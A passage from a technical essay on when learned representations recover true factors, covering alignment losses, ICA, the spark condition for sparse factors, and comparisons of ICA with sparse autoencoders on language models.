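- the partner image has factors u⁺ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is new Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every factor;
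- the encoder has exactly n coordinates, and its output is an isotropic Gaussian.

The average squared distance between partners' vectors is then at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and an encoder reaches this minimum only if its output is Qu for some orthogonal matrix Q.

Because every coordinate has variance 1, minimizing the distance between partners means maximizing their correlation. The proof splits each coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and their successors. The part of degree d has correlation ρ^d between partners, and parts of different degrees are uncorrelated. If a share w_d of the variance has degree d, the coordinate's correlation is

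w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

which equals ρ only if the coordinate is entirely linear. In nonlinear CCA, the square of one factor could displace another factor with a lower correlation, but equal correlations rule that out here.

The argument needs only a white output with mean zero. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among independent factors with additive noise and the same distribution in both views, whitening and alignment guarantee linear recovery only for Gaussian factors, whose axes ICA cannot determine. Other factors are recovered as curved functions of themselves. If all factors vary in the same way between views, the best white output is a rotation of these curved factors, which ICA could separate if at most one is Gaussian.

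The guarantee weakens gradually when training is imperfect. Let δ be the excess of the alignment loss over that of a linear encoder with the same total variance, let ε measure how far the covariance matrix is from the identity, and let a = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). After the best rotation, the mean squared error is at most

a + (ε + a)².

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.06. Unlike the bound for hidden layers, it has no constant that grows with the number of coordinates, but it limits the average error rather than the largest.

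In simulations with 2 to 1,024 Gaussian factors, a linear function of the representation explained more than 99.9% of the factors' variance. An alternative loss that controls only variances and covariances did equally well. With 1,024 factors, a linear function of InfoNCE's representation explained 72%, less than the 76% explained by a linear function of the raw observations. These tests used an encoder whose architecture matched the mixing function, so they don't show how easily an ordinary network would find the solution.

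A harder test used images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. With Gaussian joint angles and ρ = 0.99, linear recovery reached 95%. With pairs of frames from a trained controller's movements, it reached about 80% for each angle at the best frame spacing, but the angles linearly explained at most half of the representation's variance. Those movements violate several assumptions at once, so non-Gaussian angles may not be the only cause of the drop.

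### No signal for ICA, and tasks that don't need one

An exactly isotropic Gaussian representation is already white, and every rotation of it gets the same ICA score. The FastICA update is therefore zero from any starting point.

With a finite sample, FastICA would still return axes, but they would fit chance patterns in that sample. Two encoders that differ by an exact rotation share these patterns if they process the same inputs, so their ICA axes could match. New inputs would produce different axes, so a match is convincing only if FastICA finds the same axes on a fresh sample.

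Some tasks can be done equally well with any rotation of the true factors. For example, a robot can move its arm into the position shown in a picture by minimizing the squared distance between the vectors for its current view and the goal. A rotation preserves this distance, so the best actions are the same as they would be with the true factors. Klindt and colleagues prove this for any cost function that rotations leave unchanged, although the planner still has to learn how actions change the vectors. Across 30 pairs of starts and goals, straight paths in the representation trained on Gaussian angles had costs statistically indistinguishable from those of straight paths in the true joint angles.

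Nearest-neighbour search and linear classifiers with a penalty on squared weights don't need preferred axes either. But axes matter to someone who wants to interpret single coordinates or change only the size of the white square. A regression on labelled pictures can find the direction for size, but that information comes from the labels.

### Trained encoders are not exactly Gaussian

Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg only weakly enforces its target, an isotropic Gaussian. They took batches of 256 vectors with 64 coordinates each, confined the vectors to 48 dimensions and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. The adjusted batches scored as more Gaussian than any of 1,000 real Gaussian samples. When they confined the vectors to 32 dimensions, the test still accepted 90% of the batches.

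Sampling error explains much of this. If the data fill 48 of 64 dimensions evenly, the variance along a random direction typically differs from 1 by 0.10. A variance estimated from 256 Gaussian values has a standard error of 0.09, so a real difference of that size is hard to distinguish from sampling error. Using a batch of 1,024 helped, but adding more directions didn't.

The alignment term also pushes the representation away from the Gaussian target. Crops of an ambiguous photograph tend to get vectors that point in different directions, and the encoder can reduce the loss by making those vectors short. Length then depends on direction, which it doesn't in an isotropic Gaussian. The theorem of Klindt and colleagues avoids this conflict by assuming that the noise is equally strong for every image.

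ICA may therefore be able to find axes in the representations of real LeJEPA encoders. But a departure from the Gaussian isn't enough by itself, because a distribution whose density depends only on a vector's length can be far from Gaussian and still be unchanged by every rotation.

### More factors than coordinates

ICA looks for perpendicular axes in the whitened representation, so it returns at most D components. A network can represent more than D factors if only a few are active at a time. Researchers call this superposition.

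Suppose the white square can change in position, size or brightness, but only one of them changes in each picture. All three changes are equally common and equally large. An encoder with two coordinates could assign them the directions

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (1/2, √3/2) and a₃ = (−1/2, √3/2).

The pictures then lie on three lines, 60 degrees apart, so anyone who plotted the points would see the three factors. Every direction has the same variance, so whitening only rescales the points. But no two of the lines are perpendicular, so at most one ICA axis can match a factor. Kurtosis can't be used to choose a rotation either, because the fourth powers of the cosines of the angles between any direction and the three lines add up to 9/8.

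Sparsity can identify factors in such cases. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. In the example, any two columns are independent but a₁ = a₂ − a₃, so the spark is 3. If at most k factors are active at once and the spark exceeds 2k, different factor values always give different vectors. If two different sets of values gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a nontrivial combination of at most 2k columns that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark exceeds 2k.

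With one active factor the condition holds, since 3 > 2. With two it fails, and the vector (1, 0) could then mean either a change of 1 in position or a change of 1 in size together with −1 in brightness. The spark can't exceed D + 1, so the condition allows at most D/2 active factors. The condition is also hard to check. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large matrices.

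### When a classifier preserves sparse factors

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) applies this condition to classifiers. It assumes the true label probabilities are a softmax of W*u, where u contains the factors. The rank of W*, written r, is the number of linearly independent combinations of factors that the labels depend on.

If the encoder has at least r coordinates, every optimal encoder equals Au plus a part that the classifier ignores. The proof compares likelihood ratios, as Roeder and colleagues did. With fewer than r coordinates, no encoder can match the true probabilities, and the best one is generically nonlinear in the factors. In simulations with r = 8, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones with 2, 4 and 6 coordinates, and both made nearly perfect predictions with 8 and 10.

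That negative result concerns recovering the true factors, not agreement between runs. If all optimal encoders make the same predictions, the argument of Roeder and colleagues still shows that they are linearly related, so every run could learn the same distorted representation up to a linear map.

For sparse factors, Zhou and Klindt write W* = U*A*, where A* compresses n factors into r combinations. If at most k factors are active and the spark of A* exceeds 2k, then the encoder's matrix A loses the same information as A* and has the same spark. Each factor vector u is therefore the only k-sparse solution for its encoded vector, even when n is much larger than the number of coordinates. Two classifiers with equal predictions preserve the same sparse factors, whatever linear map relates them.

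However, finding this solution requires knowing A, and an analyst who sees only the representation doesn't know it. Dictionary learning therefore has to estimate A and the factors together. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of sparse autoencoders, this also requires sufficiently diverse factor values.

In simulations with 16 factors and 8 coordinates, a sparse solver given A recovered the factors almost perfectly when one, two or three were active at a time, while ordinary linear regression explained about half of their variance. Dictionary learning without A reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of about 0.86 with one active factor and did worse with more. The encoder was linear and received the factors directly, so the test didn't include the nonlinear mixing that the theorem allows.

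### Non-negative activations

Zhou and Klindt also describe training that determines the axes without ICA. They assume that the factors are nonnegative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed. The encoder has one coordinate per factor, and its activations are nonnegative, with a fixed total variance within classes. Among the optimal classifiers, training selects the one with the lowest average squared activation, or energy.

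For example, let p and s be independent exponential variables with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that returns p has energy E[p²] = 2. The mixture (p + s)/√2 has the same variance but a higher mean, which raises its energy to 3. The mixture (p − s)/√2 has energy 1, but some of its activations are negative. The lowest-energy encoder with nonnegative activations therefore represents each factor with its own neuron, up to order and positive scale.

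In simulations with five factors, weight decay stood in for the energy cost. Without it, only 3 of 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million training steps. With a weight decay of 0.03, all 10 did, and their median MCC was 0.987. But encoders that could return negative values averaged an MCC of 0.968 with the same weight decay, so non-negative activations were hardly necessary here.

When Zhou and Klindt flipped the sign of each factor with probability 0.5, the MCC fell to 0.049. This score may be misleading, because the classes then carry information only about the factors' absolute values. An encoder that separated these absolute values perfectly would also score near 0.

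They then tested whether neurons that respond to a single concept have counterparts in other systems. For each neuron, they compared an automated interpretability score with its highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other system. The two measures were positively related in all 12 comparisons among four vision networks, and more weakly so among GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. For neurons from the visual cortex of two macaques, 58 in one and 110 in the other, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.16, and neither was statistically significant. These results are weak evidence for the theorems, because noise could also produce such a relationship by making neurons harder to interpret and to match.

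### Sparse dictionaries and ICA on language models

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary with many more directions than the representation has coordinates. It describes each vector as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, and the weights form the vector's code. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) require retraining to recover both the same dictionary and the same codes, up to a signed permutation. They prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. In the example with three lines, if two autoencoders have the same dictionary and allow two active directions, one could describe (1, 0) as a₁ and the other as a₂ − a₃.

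Their remedy is a stricter form of the spark condition. For any two observed codes, every weighted sum of the directions they use must have a squared length between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of the weight vector. A small δ keeps the codes stable even when reconstruction is imperfect. For the three lines with one active factor, δ = 0.5.

| | ICA | Sparse dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|
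| Number of factors | At most D | Can exceed D |
| Assumption about the factors | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Few active at a time, in varied combinations |
| Assumption about their directions | Linearly independent | Spark above 2k, or a small δ |

Neither set of assumptions implies the other. Sparse factors may depend on one another, whereas ICA assumes independence. ICA can also separate factors that are not sparse, such as a uniformly distributed position and size that are almost never zero.

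Liu and Han compared ICA with published sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. ICA did about as well as the autoencoders when a classifier could use only a few components to recognize, for example, a news category. Liu and Han also removed the components most associated with one category and measured whether this harmed that category's classifier more than the others. ICA did better when few components were removed, but the autoencoders matched or outperformed it when many were removed.

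The directions that the two methods find partly overlap. For random samples of ICA components, Liu and Han computed each component's largest absolute cosine with any autoencoder direction. The median was 0.42 to 0.44 in all three models. Roughly 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would give about 0.15, so the median is well above chance. The lowest values, 0.08 to 0.10, were no better than chance.

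Annotators gave 127 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components a label with high confidence. They didn't label autoencoder directions or random ones under the same protocol, so this figure doesn't show which method's directions are easier to interpret. All the comparisons also used a single trained copy of each language model, so they don't show whether either method would find the same directions after retraining.
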